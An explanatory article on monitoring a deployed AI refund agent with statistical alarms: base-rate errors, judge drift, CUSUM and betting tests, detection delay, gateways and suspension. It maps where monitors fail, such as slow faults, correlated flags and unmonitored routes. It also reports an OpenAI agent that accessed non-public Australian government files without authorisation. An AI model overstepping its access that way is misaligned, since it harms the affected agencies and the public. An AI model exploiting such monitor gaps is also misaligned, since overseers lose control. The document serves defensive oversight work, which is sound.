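The trial also has to resemble the conditions in which the system will later run. When *ConfGuard* moved from machines with steady operating conditions to machines whose conditions kept switching, it wrongly rejected 4.0% of healthy windows on average, and 6.1% in one repetition. A shop that measures its agent in a quiet February should measure it again before the Christmas returns, when customers' reasons for wanting a refund may be different.

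## How often will a well-behaved system be suspended?

By the last section's estimate, the rule of 12 flags in 200 actions suspends the healthy refund agent about once every six months. That estimate assumes that the judge's error rates stay constant, its errors are independent and the shop runs only one agent. False suspensions can become much more common if any of these assumptions fails.

### Rare violations make most flags wrong

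In 10,000 actions, the healthy agent commits 50 violations, and the judge flags 40 of them. The judge also flags 1% of the 9,950 compliant actions, or about 100. Only 40 of the 140 flags are therefore correct:

share of correct flags = (0.8 × 0.005) ÷ (0.8 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995) ≈ 29%

After the faulty update, the same judge is right about 90% of the actions it flags, because violations are twenty times as common.

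Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer break-ins. He imagined a small installation that produces a million audit records a day, including 20 left by two break-ins. Suppose a detector catches every break-in and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000. A third of its alarms would still be false. If it wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, about 98% would be false. Missing some break-ins affects the share of false alarms much less. At the lower false-flag rate, a detector that catches only 70% of break-ins would still be right in 58% of its alarms.

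Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring such alarms, although he relied on studies of plant operators because nobody had tested this in computer security. He also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers produce more harmless records without producing more break-ins.

Because 71% of the healthy agent's flags are mistakes, the judge's false-flag rate largely determines how often chance alone suspends the agent. Halving that rate would lower the healthy flag rate from 1.4% to 0.9%. Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of the content its users see breaks its policies. It tunes the model's instructions to minimise false flags while still catching a required share of violations (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

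The shop can also have an employee read the 12 flags before the software suspends the agent. On average, three or four flags will be correct if the agent is healthy, and about ten if the faulty update caused the alarm. If the shop suspends the agent only when at least eight are correct, an employee who made no mistakes would cancel more than 99% of chance suspensions and approve about 97% of warranted ones. A faulty agent would issue about three more wrongful refunds during every ten minutes of reading. Similarly, when Pinterest's estimate jumps, its software labels the same sample again and sends the most influential flags to policy experts before anyone accepts the change as real.

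### Estimating the violation rate from the flag rate

If the shop knows its judge's error rates, it can work backwards from flags to violations. Solving the earlier flag-rate equation for the violation rate gives:

violation rate = (flag rate − 0.01) ÷ (0.8 − 0.01)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for disease screening. The table applies it to the healthy agent's flag rate of 1.395% and the faulty agent's 8.9%, first with the assumed error rates and then with others.

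| Share of violations flagged | Share of compliant actions flagged | Violation rate if 1.395% are flagged | Violation rate if 8.9% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 0.75% | 10.2% |
| 80% | 1.4% | About zero | 9.5% |
| 60% | 1% | 0.67% | 13.4% |

An error of 0.4 percentage points in the false-flag rate is enough to reduce the estimate of the healthy agent's violations to zero. The estimate for the faulty agent depends more on the share of violations that the judge catches.

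The correction makes little difference when violations are common and false flags nearly cancel out missed violations. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in skill packages for agents, used a classifier that wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless packages and caught 82.5% of vulnerable ones. The classifier flagged 26.1% of all packages, and the correction raised the estimate only to 26.5%. Pinterest applies the correction when the false-flag rate is at least about a tenth of the measured violation rate, and at the shop the false-flag rate is about seven-tenths of the measured rate.

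Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate the uncertainty of the corrected rate. Let *p* be the flag rate over *n* actions and *v* the estimated violation rate. Staff have labelled *m*₁ violations, of which the judge flags a share *r*, and *m*₀ compliant actions, of which it flags a share *f*. Then:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *v*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *v*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*r* − *f*)²

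With a week of flags, 1,000 labelled compliant refunds and 100 labelled violations, the shop would estimate the healthy agent's violation rate at 0.5%, give or take 0.8 percentage points. About 96% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-flag rate. Narrowing the margin to 0.25 points would take roughly 17,000 labelled compliant refunds. Staff could get the same precision without the judge by reading about 3,000 random refunds.

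The correction is still useful because the shop can reuse the labels every week, while a direct estimate needs new ones. But reusing them assumes that the judge has not changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when *r* and *f* are close, because the formula divides by their difference.

The formula fails if the monitor never flags anything, because *r* and *f* are then both zero and it becomes zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate responded only to crashes and fixed checks, so the judge's quality scores had no effect on it. If the shop's monitor has a flag rate of zero,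 staff should check the monitor before concluding that the agent behaves well.

### Checking after every action

A statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 5% chance of flagging a well-behaved system each time it is run. After 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Checks of overlapping windows share most of their data, so the chance rises more slowly, but it keeps rising for as long as the monitor runs.

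Li (*Who Drifted*, 2026) measured the effect on a monitor that looks for changes in a judge. The judge repeatedly scored examples that people had already scored, and the monitor tracked the gap between the judge's scores and theirs. Li compared three tests on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with 60 streams per condition, using one dataset of AI assistants' answers and one of summaries.

The rolling z-test compares the recent average gap with its starting value at the 5% level after every new score. Li describes it as the industry default. Page–Hinkley, an older method, adds up deviations from the expected average. Li set its alarm level using separate streams that contained no change. The third method is a betting test. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for answers first, then for summaries.

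| Test | False alarms when nothing changed | New judge model detected | Stricter instructions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |
| Betting test | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |

The z-test was faster when it worked. On answers, it typically detected the new model after 130 items, compared with 498 for the betting test. But in 16 of the 60 runs with a change, it raised an alarm before the change happened. Li did not test a z-test with a threshold adjusted for repeated checking, so the results are evidence against repeated checking without that correction, not against rolling windows in general. The shop's rule of 12 in 200 already includes such a correction.

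### How a betting test works

A betting test treats the flags as a gamble against the claim that the agent is healthy. The shop chooses an allowed flag rate *q* and a bet size *b*. The test starts with a wealth of 1, and after each action the software multiplies it by:

1 + *b*(*X* − *q*)

Here *X* is 1 if the judge flagged the action and 0 otherwise. With *q* = 0.02 and *b* = 5, a flagged action multiplies wealth by 5.9 and an unflagged action multiplies it by 0.9. At a flag rate of exactly 2%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.02 × 5.9 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 1. At any lower rate, wealth falls on average.

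If the bets are never favourable, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. With α at 1%, the alarm sounds at a wealth of 100. The shop can check after every action for years, and the total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 1%. This holds even if the flags are not independent, as long as the chance of a flag never exceeds 2%, whatever has happened before.

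After the faulty update, wealth typically grows by 6.4% per action and reaches 100 after about 74 actions, or 22 minutes. But the test needs restarts because wealth shrinks by 7.6% per action while the agent is healthy. After a healthy day of 4,800 actions, wealth is so close to zero that the faulty agent would need about 6,200 actions, or 31 hours, to trigger the alarm.

The shop could restart it every morning, but a fault that began in the afternoon might go undetected until the next day. Resetting wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1 works better, but it weakens the guarantee. Each fresh run lasts at least one action and has at most a chance α of ending in a false alarm, so false alarms are at least 1/α actions apart on average. To guarantee an average of at least 30 days, or 144,000 actions, between false alarms, the shop would have to raise the threshold to 144,000. The alarm would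 then take about 192 actions to detect the faulty update, compared with 123 for the rule of 12 in 200.

That guarantee covers an agent whose flag rate is as high as 2%. At the healthy agent's actual rate of 1.4%, and with independent flags, false alarms would be at least 20 years apart on average. A threshold of 5,000 would still leave at least three months between them and reduce the delay to about 137 actions. So the betting test detects this fault about as quickly as a well-chosen window, with the advantage that its guarantee does not require independent flags.

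The bet size also determines which faults the test can find. With *b* = 5, wealth tends to grow only if the flag rate is above about 5.6%. With *b* = 1, that threshold drops to about 2.9%, but serious faults take longer to detect. In Li's test, each bet instead depends on earlier results and can be close to zero while those results look normal, which slows the loss of wealth.

### When the judge changes

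If an update raises the judge's false-flag rate from 1% to 5%, the healthy agent's flag rate becomes 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995, or 5.4%. A full window of 200 actions then contains almost 11 flags on average and has a nearly 40% chance of containing 12 or more, so the monitor will probably suspend the agent within hours. If the correction formula still uses the old error rates, it estimates a violation rate of 5.5%, 11 times the true rate. The betting test doesn't help either, because it tests the flag rate, which really has risen.

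Pinterest keeps its labelling model on a fixed version where it can and checks each new version on examples labelled by experts. This works for changes the operator knows about. A supplier may also change a model without announcing it, and Li's method is meant to detect that.

Li keeps a fixed set of human-labelled examples, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Because the examples and their labels stay the same, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. At the shop, the anchors would be old refunds that staff had labelled, which a faulty update to the refund agent cannot affect.

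In Li's design, a cheap judge scores every item, and an expensive one checks a sample to correct it. One betting test monitors the anchors and another monitors the product. If only the product test raises an alarm, the verdict is that the product has changed. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the product test (the "guard window"), the verdict is that the judge has changed.

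The experiments used Gemini models as judges. The main set-up had 200 anchors and scored one after every five items, and the expensive judge also scored 30% of the items. Li changed the judge in two realistic ways. Replacing it with a newer model raised scores slightly, by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling it to score more strictly lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on answers and by 0.10 to 0.23 on summaries.

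The stricter instructions are more relevant to false suspension, because they make a healthy product look worse. The table shows how often the method wrongly blamed the product. Half of the 120 runs for each dataset changed only the judge, and the other half also made the product worse.

| Guard window | Product blamed, answers | Product blamed, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
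| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The method blamed the judge in every other run. Li's abstract reports the perfect result on summaries as 240 of 240, but the detailed results cover 120 runs. Summaries were easier because the stricter instructions changed their scores more.

The method never attributed the replacement model's effect on scores to the product. This was partly inevitable, because Li's product test reacts only to falling scores and the new model gave higher ones. The method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With only 50 anchors, scored once every 20 items, it did so in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

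Too few anchors can also lead to false accusations. Li simulated a large drop in the judge's scores, using the smaller set of anchors and a guard window of 50 items. Although only the judge had changed, the method attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on answers and 58 of 60 on summaries. The product test had reached its threshold long before the anchor test could reach its own.

When the method reports that the judge has changed, the agent may also have changed. Li counted "judge" as the correct answer when both had changed, since a changed judge makes the product test unreliable. If the shop got this answer, staff should disregard the recent flags and examine the agent in some other way. The method also missed 17 of 60 real declines in answer quality when the judge had not changed.

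If the agent is at fault, it will make about 30 wrongful refunds while the shop waits 300 actions to find out what changed. The shop could instead have the judge recheck all its anchors as soon as the alarm sounds. Suppose the shop keeps 200 compliant refunds for this purpose. The old judge would flag about two of them and the changed one about ten. If the shop concludes that the judge has changed whenever six or more are flagged, it will detect a real change about 93% of the time and mistake an unchanged judge for a changed one less than 2% of the time.

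When the returns policy changes, the anchors' old labels may no longer be right. Anchors also may not reveal a change that affects only one kind of case, such as gift orders, if they include few cases of that kind. Li's main set-up cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every item, and anchors accounted for 20 of those 64 percentage points.

### One mistake that produces many flags

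Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle and the returns policy covers recalled goods, but the judge misinterprets "recalled" to mean that the customer changed their mind. Twelve customers return the kettle on the same afternoon, and the judge flags all twelve refunds. The monitor then suspends a well-behaved agent because the judge misinterpreted one word.

Errors like this greatly increase the chance of a false suspension, even if the average flag rate stays the same. If flags are independent, a full window from the healthy agent has about a 0.004% chance of containing 12 or more. If they come in groups of four at the same average rate, three groups are enough to reach 12, and the chance rises to about 3.4%.

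The betting test is also vulnerable, because once the judge has misread one recall, the chance that it flags the next is far above the 2% that the guarantee allows. With a bet of 5, three flags in a row multiply wealth by about 205, enough to pass a threshold of 100.

Zhang and colleagues found that the coffee agent's judge consistently made the same mistake. The judge's notes described a problem with order confirmation or the shopping cart in 114 conversations. In 113 of them, it marked the agent down for "brand voice" because its scoring form had no category for such problems. If the company had suspended the agent for a high rate of brand-voice failures, staff would have looked for rudeness, but only one of the 121 notes filed under that heading was about tone.

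It is better for the shop to keep the full count of flags and have someone read one or two from each group with the same apparent cause before suspending the agent. If the judge has made the same mistake throughout a group, a few examples will usually reveal it. Counting each group as one flag would hide the faults the shop most needs to find, because an agent that misreads one clause of the returns policy also produces many flags with the same cause.

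Errors can also persist from one day to the next. Pinterest compares weekly averages, which vary less than daily figures if each day's error is independent. By Dobi and colleagues' formula, a correlation of 0.3 between any two days' errors would make the variance of the weekly average 2.8 times as large as it would be with independent errors. They therefore treat the calculation for independent days as a best case and test it against past data. They also report that, for many policies, daily changes come more from unclear policy interpretation and shifts in the type of content than from sampling error. Labelling more items doesn't fix either problem.

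### A thousand agents

The rule of 12 in 200 produces about 0.16 false suspensions per agent in 30 days. A company with 1,000 similar agents would have about 160 false suspensions a month, or five a day. If each agent developed a real fault once a year, there would be fewer than three warranted suspensions a day. Only about a third of all suspensions would be warranted, even though each monitor wrongly suspended its agent only about twice a year. Axelsson made the same argument about alarms on single records.

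Raising the threshold solves this problem but moderately delays detection. With a threshold of 16 flags in 200 actions, the whole fleet would have about one false suspension every four months. Detecting the faulty update would take about 176 actions instead of 123, so each fault would lead to about five more wrongful refunds.

For a betting test, the company can divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among its agents. With 1,000 agents, each threshold becomes 1,000 times as high, but this adds only about 111 actions to the delay because wealth grows exponentially. Li likewise divides the permitted chance among several tests of one judge. Five scoring criteria, each tested for higher and lower scores, make ten tests, so if the overall chance is 10%, each test's threshold is 100 instead of 10.

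If all the agents share one judge, a change in that judge could suspend hundreds of healthy agents on the same day and send up to 200,000 actions an hour to staff. A higher threshold would do little to prevent this. The company could therefore make the software check the judge on its anchors whenever, say, 20 agents reach their thresholds within an hour. The agents may also share a faulty update, so the company should not assume that the judge is the cause.

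### Calibrated thresholds for single tasks

Researchers have also developed false-alarm limits for monitors that stop an agent during a single task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with a verifier, a model that scores the agent's work after each step. It then calculates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing trajectory than in a successful one. If this ratio were exact, it would behave like the wealth in a betting test, and raising an alarm when it reached 1/α would keep the false-alarm rate below α.

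In practice, the software has to estimate the ratio from labelled examples, so the guarantee may fail. E-valuator therefore takes a separate set of successful trajectories, records the highest ratio each one reached, and chooses a threshold that few successful trajectories should exceed.

A stricter limit on false alarms requires more examples. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues used, a 10% limit requires at least 49 successful trajectories, and a 1% limit requires at least 765. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm.

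The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions, when the researchers allowed false alarms on 40% of successful trajectories.

| Method | Failing trajectories caught | Successful trajectories stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, fixed threshold | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on 1/α | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

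E-valuator caught the most failures among the methods that stayed within the limit. But it also stopped almost a third of the successful trajectories, a rate few companies would accept.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compared E-valuator with its own single calibrated threshold on the raw score. On mathematics problems, the more cautious version of the simple threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator. Simple thresholds also raised alarms earlier, after about half of the solution. The 1/α version of E-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limit in tests with one model when the limit was 5% or 10%.

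Sadhuka and colleagues had found that E-valuator was faster. The two papers used different verifiers, and the way they measured speed may explain some of the disagreement. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* measured delay only for the failures that a monitor caught. By that measure, a monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end will look slower than one that misses them, even though missing them is no better.

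Neither method can separate successful trajectories from failing ones if the verifier gives them similar scores. On the mathematics problems, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* replaced the verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%.

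The simple threshold can also limit missed failures instead of false alarms. An operator might prefer this if one missed failure could do great harm. But when the paper set a low limit on missed failures, false alarms became frequent.

These methods monitor single outputs or trajectories, not a violation rate across many. A 5% false-alarm limit at the shop would apply to each customer session. With five actions in a session, the agent handles 40 sessions an hour, so the monitor could stop two healthy sessions an hour and still meet its target. The shop would need a window or a betting test to decide how many stopped sessions justify suspending the agent. If the monitor also caught 80% of the sessions with a violation, it would stop about 7% of the healthy agent's sessions, so the allowed rate *q* would have to be above that.

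## How much harm is done before the alarm?

If the alarm goes off at 12 flags in 200 actions, the agent takes about 123 actions under the faulty update before it is triggered, and pays about 12 wrongful refunds in that time.

### Where the time goes

Before a wrongful refund leads to a suspension, the software must log the action, the judge must read it, enough flags must accumulate, and a person or program must cut off the payment tool. The table assumes the judge takes five seconds per action and an employee spends ten minutes reading the flags before the cut-off.

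| Part of the delay | Time | Wrongful refunds paid meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the log | Under a second | Almost none |
| Judging the action | 5 seconds | 0.03 |
| Gathering 12 flags | 37 minutes | 12 |
| Reading the flags and cutting off payments | 10 minutes | 3 |

Gathering flags takes nearly four-fifths of the time. A judge that answered in milliseconds would prevent one wrongful refund at the shop for about every 36 faults.

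In a different set-up, such as one with a nightly batch of log entries, another part of the delay can be the longest. If the alarm is an email that arrives at 18:00 and nobody opens it until 9:00 the next morning, the agent pays 300 more wrongful refunds.

### Quickest change detection

Statisticians call the problem of gathering just enough evidence "quickest change detection." Observations follow one distribution until an unknown moment and a different one afterwards. The detector should raise an alarm soon after that moment and rarely before it.

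Xie recommends this approach for deployed language models. The operator scores each completed interaction, combines the scores so far into a statistic *W*, and raises an alarm the first time *W* exceeds a limit *b*. The limit is high enough to make false alarms rare while the system behaves as it did in a reference period. The shop's rolling window is an example of this method, where *W* is the number of flags in the last 200 actions. Xie also warns that interactions depend on one another, because users react to earlier answers, and that behaviour may keep shifting after the first change. The article is a position piece for statisticians and reports no experiments.

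A window treats a flag from 199 actions ago exactly like a flag from the last action, and then drops it completely. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, has no window. After each action, the software updates a running total *S*:

S = max(0, S + log likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the judge's verdict is for the faulty agent and for the healthy one. With flag rates of 8.9% and 1.395%, the shop gets:

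- for a flag, ln(0.089 ÷ 0.01395) ≈ +1.85
- for an unflagged action, ln(0.911 ÷ 0.98605) ≈ −0.08

A single flag raises *S* from 0 to 1.85, and about 23 unflagged actions bring it back to 0. The healthy agent produces a flag about every 72 actions, so the effect of one flag has usually disappeared before the next arrives. The faulty agent produces one about every 11 actions, so *S* climbs. Its average gain per action is:

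0.089 × 1.85 − 0.911 × 0.08 ≈ 0.093

With a threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.21, the alarm takes about 100 actions to go off (9.21 ÷ 0.093). Those actions take half an hour and include ten wrongful refunds. Six flags within 30 actions reach the threshold, as do ten within 127, so the rule reacts quickly to a burst but also catches a slower build-up.

This threshold guarantees an average of at least 10,000 actions, or about two days, between false alarms, but a closer approximation puts the average at about 370,000 actions, or 11 weeks. If the shop raised the threshold to about 10.1, false suspensions would be as rare as under the rule of 12 in 200, and the delay would be about 106 actions instead of 123. The shorter delay would prevent fewer than two wrongful refunds per fault. The running-total rule is closely related to the betting test that resets its wealth to 1, since the logarithm of that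 wealth is also a running total that resets to 0.

Individual delays vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 60 actions. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) reports a similar spread for sequential tests on the event records of simulated groups of agents, some of which broke the group's rules on purpose. The median delay was 71 steps, but a quarter of the delays were longer than 177. Quick detection also did not guarantee much protection. After an alarm, the system adjusted the agents' rewards or patched their decision rules instead of stopping them, and compromised interactions typically fell by only 11.9%.

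### How short the delay can be

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applies a lower bound on delay that Gary Lorden published in 1971:

average delay ≥ ln(γ) ÷ D

Here γ is the required average number of observations between false alarms, and *D* is the average log likelihood ratio per observation after the change, which is 0.093 for the shop. The bound assumes independent observations whose distribution changes once, from one fixed distribution to another. It becomes accurate only as γ grows very large. With γ at 10,000, the formula gives 99 actions, but a CUSUM tuned to that false-alarm rate would need only about 60. The formula is therefore useful for seeing what would shorten the shop's delay, but it does not give a strict minimum.

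By this formula, tolerating ten times as many false alarms shortens the delay by only about 25 actions, because γ appears inside a logarithm. A better judge shortens the delay by increasing *D*. Halving the judge's false-flag rate to 0.5% would cut the delay from 99 actions to 79, and a judge that made no mistakes would cut it to 44. Even then, the agent would pay about four wrongful refunds before the alarm, because a healthy agent also breaks policy occasionally, so one or two violations are weak evidence.

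Itkin's experiment also suggests that the quality of individual verdicts matters more than the method of adding them up. It measured how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a language model produced between the start of a hallucination, where the model makes something up, and the alarm. Of the 2,700 generated texts in the test set, 943 included a hallucination. Each detector used 33 measurements per token and had to average 100 hallucination-free tokens between false alarms.

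| Detector | Average delay among hallucinations caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Better score for each token, no accumulation | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a cumulative sum | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
| Lower bound | 1.3 tokens | – |

About two-thirds of the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens came from scoring each token better. Adding up the evidence over time accounted for another 4.5 tokens. The best detector was still about nine times slower than the bound of 1.3 tokens, mainly because its score used less than a quarter of the information Itkin estimated was in the measurements. Extra measurements and a different training objective did not close the gap. Itkin treats the bound as an order-of-magnitude estimate because neighbouring tokens are not independent and the data come from a single collection.

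The delays in the table also leave out every hallucination the detector missed. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the text, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

### A moderate rise

Suppose an update raises the agent's violation rate to 2% instead of 10%. The flag rate rises from 1.4% to 2.6%, so a window of 200 actions averages about five flags. Fewer than 1% of full windows reach 12 flags. The agent commits about four violations an hour, compared with one before the update.

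Chance clusters of flags eventually trip the rule, but only after about 7,500 actions on average. That takes a day and a half, during which the agent commits about 150 violations, compared with 12 under the severe fault. The milder fault does more damage because it takes much longer to detect. For small rises in the flag rate, *D* is roughly proportional to the square of the rise, so a fault half as large takes about four times as long to detect and causes about twice as much total harm.

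A CUSUM built for the severe fault doesn't solve this. At a flag rate of 2.6%, its total falls by about 0.03 per action on average and keeps returning to 0. It climbs reliably only if the agent breaks policy in more than about 4% of its actions. The shop could run a second CUSUM built for a 2% violation rate, which would detect the mild fault after about 2,250 actions, or 11 hours, and 45 violations. By the earlier approximation, it would add only about one false suspension every two years.

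The alarm would come even sooner if an employee checked each flag and counted only the confirmed violations. At a 2% violation rate, there would be only about five flags an hour to check. The rate of confirmed flags rises from 0.4% to 1.6%, a much clearer change, so a CUSUM on them would raise the alarm after about 900 actions and about 18 violations. The employee would have to keep up with the flags and judge them correctly.

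Even after detecting the mild fault, the shop may prefer not to suspend the agent. At $60 each, the three extra violations an hour cost $180, while having staff do the agent's work costs an extra $600 an hour. Repairing the agent while it runs is therefore cheaper, and suspension saves money only above a violation rate of about 5.5%. The comparison would change if the violations harmed customers instead of costing the shop money.

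*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) gives a general limit on how many harmful events above the accepted rate can pass unnoticed. If a monitor tests for many possible raised rates at once and permanently stops the system at the first alarm, this excess grows at most about as fast as the square root of the operating time, so running the system four times as long allows about twice the excess. The limit is on the number of events and does not cover irreversible harm done before the alarm.

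### A single grave act

Suppose the refund agent can also export customer records, and it sends the whole customer list to a stranger. If the judge flags the export, *S* rises by 1.85, a fifth of the way to the threshold. Even if the judge gave the flag enough weight to suspend the agent at once, the stranger would already have the list.

The operator has to stop such an act before it happens. The most reliable way is not to give a refund agent any tool that can export the list. If the agent needs the tool, the software can hold every export until a person approves it. Staff couldn't practically review all 4,800 actions a day, but if one action in 1,000 is an export, they would have only about five a day to review. The automated judge would be a weak substitute for a person, since it misses one violation in five.

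A case from 2026 shows how long a single act can go unnoticed. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files without authorisation on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. OpenAI had given an experimental internal model a research task about public spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

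Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. It dates the access to 19 June, Australian time.

| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 18 June to 12 August | Up to 55 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
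| From the email to taking the portal offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |

The longest part of this delay was the time before anyone recognised what the agent had done, and none of the delay came from gathering flags. OpenAI found the incident when it reviewed past training and evaluation runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The review covered "billions" of runs, so one run, or even a few dozen, could not have noticeably changed an overall violation rate.

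OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's notification email then went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, as Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports, and nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours. Australian government systems had also failed to detect the access, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

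An alarm on the same day would probably have come too late to keep the agent out of the files, but it could have let Services Australia fix the weakness almost three months sooner and given OpenAI reason to check its other runs. The company's review eventually found activity involving four Australian government organisations. An early investigation is also more likely to find fresh evidence, and OpenAI's account changed even after the notice. Its email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but by the end of the month the company listed credentials among the material accessed. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

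### The objection that monitoring comes too late

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues that monitoring is not governance, because a monitor can detect a violation only after the agent has acted. If the operator lets a monitor block actions, McCann counts it as part of the mechanism that decides what the agent can do, and no longer as a monitor.

McCann adds that small gaps in a monitor's view matter more as an agent does more. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, the chance that at least one of *n* independent actions escapes its view is:

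1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives 63% after 100 actions and over 99.99% after 1,000. But an unseen action may comply with policy. If the refund agent breaks policy in 0.5% of its unseen actions too, the chance of an unseen violation in 100 actions is only about 0.5%. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the software misses every refund sent through a payment route it doesn't monitor.

McCann instead proposes building agents whose code cannot act directly and can only produce structured requests, such as "refund $60 on order 8841". A single gateway checks each request and carries it out or refuses it, so every action passes through the check. McCann supports this with Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour will comply with a policy. The gateway avoids this problem because it examines the form of each request and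 doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

This is a strong argument for enforcing the $200 limit at a gateway, and for requiring approval there before any export of customer records. It is much weaker for the returns policy, which is semantic, because the gateway would have to consult the judge before each payment, and the judge would make the same mistakes then as it does afterwards. McCann's own criticism of content filters, that nobody can fully specify in formal terms what counts as a violation in ordinary language, applies here too. McCann also acknowledges that a gateway enforces a bad policy as strictly as a good one, and that most existing agent systems would need rebuilding.

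Checks on single actions also miss faults that appear only over many actions. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, point out that an agent can stay within its permissions while its behaviour gradually drifts. They agree with McCann that a purely reactive monitor finds violations only after the harm is done, and they propose estimating the risk before each action from the agent's recent history. They have built the software but have not yet measured how well it works.

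The shop can use its judge both before payment and in the counter. The table compares results for the first eight hours after the severe fault, assuming flagged refunds wait for an employee who always decides correctly.

| Arrangement | Wrongful refunds paid in eight hours |
|---|---|
| The agent is suspended after 12 flags in 200 actions | 12 |
| Flagged refunds wait for an employee, with no suspension | 32 |
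| Both | 2 or 3 |

The check alone stops four in five wrongful refunds but lets four an hour through for as long as the fault lasts. Using only the counter ends the fault, but the shop pays every wrongful refund that the counter uses as evidence. With both, most of that evidence comes from refunds the check blocked before the shop paid them, provided the software counts blocked attempts as flags. When the agent is working properly, about three customers an hour still have to wait for an employee, two of them with valid claims.

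The check and the flag rate fail together if they rely on the same judge. If an update leads the agent to make a kind of wrongful refund that the judge doesn't recognise, those refunds pass the check and the flag rate doesn't rise.

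## What does a suspension stop, and how does the system return?

Marking the refund agent as "suspended" does not by itself stop refunds. The agent may still have a valid login to the payment tool and three approved refunds in a queue, and it may have already asked a second agent to send vouchers to unhappy customers. Unless the shop revokes the login, cancels the queued refunds and withdraws the voucher request, refunds and vouchers can still go out after the suspension.

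### What the shop has to withdraw

New actions are the easiest to stop. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a control system in which an agent asks for authorisation before each action, and the software checks whether the agent has been stopped. A suspension therefore takes effect at the agent's next action. The alternative is to wait for the agent's credential (the digital pass that proves its identity to other software) to expire. If the shop's credentials lasted ten minutes, the faulty agent could take up to 33 more actions, including about three wrongful refunds.

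The lookup has to be fast because it delays every request. It also has to run outside the agent's own program, because a fault in that program could otherwise disable both. Oswal and Cadeddu work for the company behind the system. The system runs in a few private pilots, and they report no measured outcomes.

If an agent's credentials still work after its program is shut down, it can restart with the same identity and permissions. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists leaving the credentials active as a common mistake. AWS recommends saving a copy of the agent's memory, sessions and pending operations, then revoking its credentials, then notifying any software that depends on it. The copy helps staff find the cause, but the agent can keep acting while the copy is being made. At the shop, a one-minute delay would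 allow about a third of a wrongful refund on average. If the agent were exporting customer records, the shop should revoke the credentials first and accept that it may lose some evidence.

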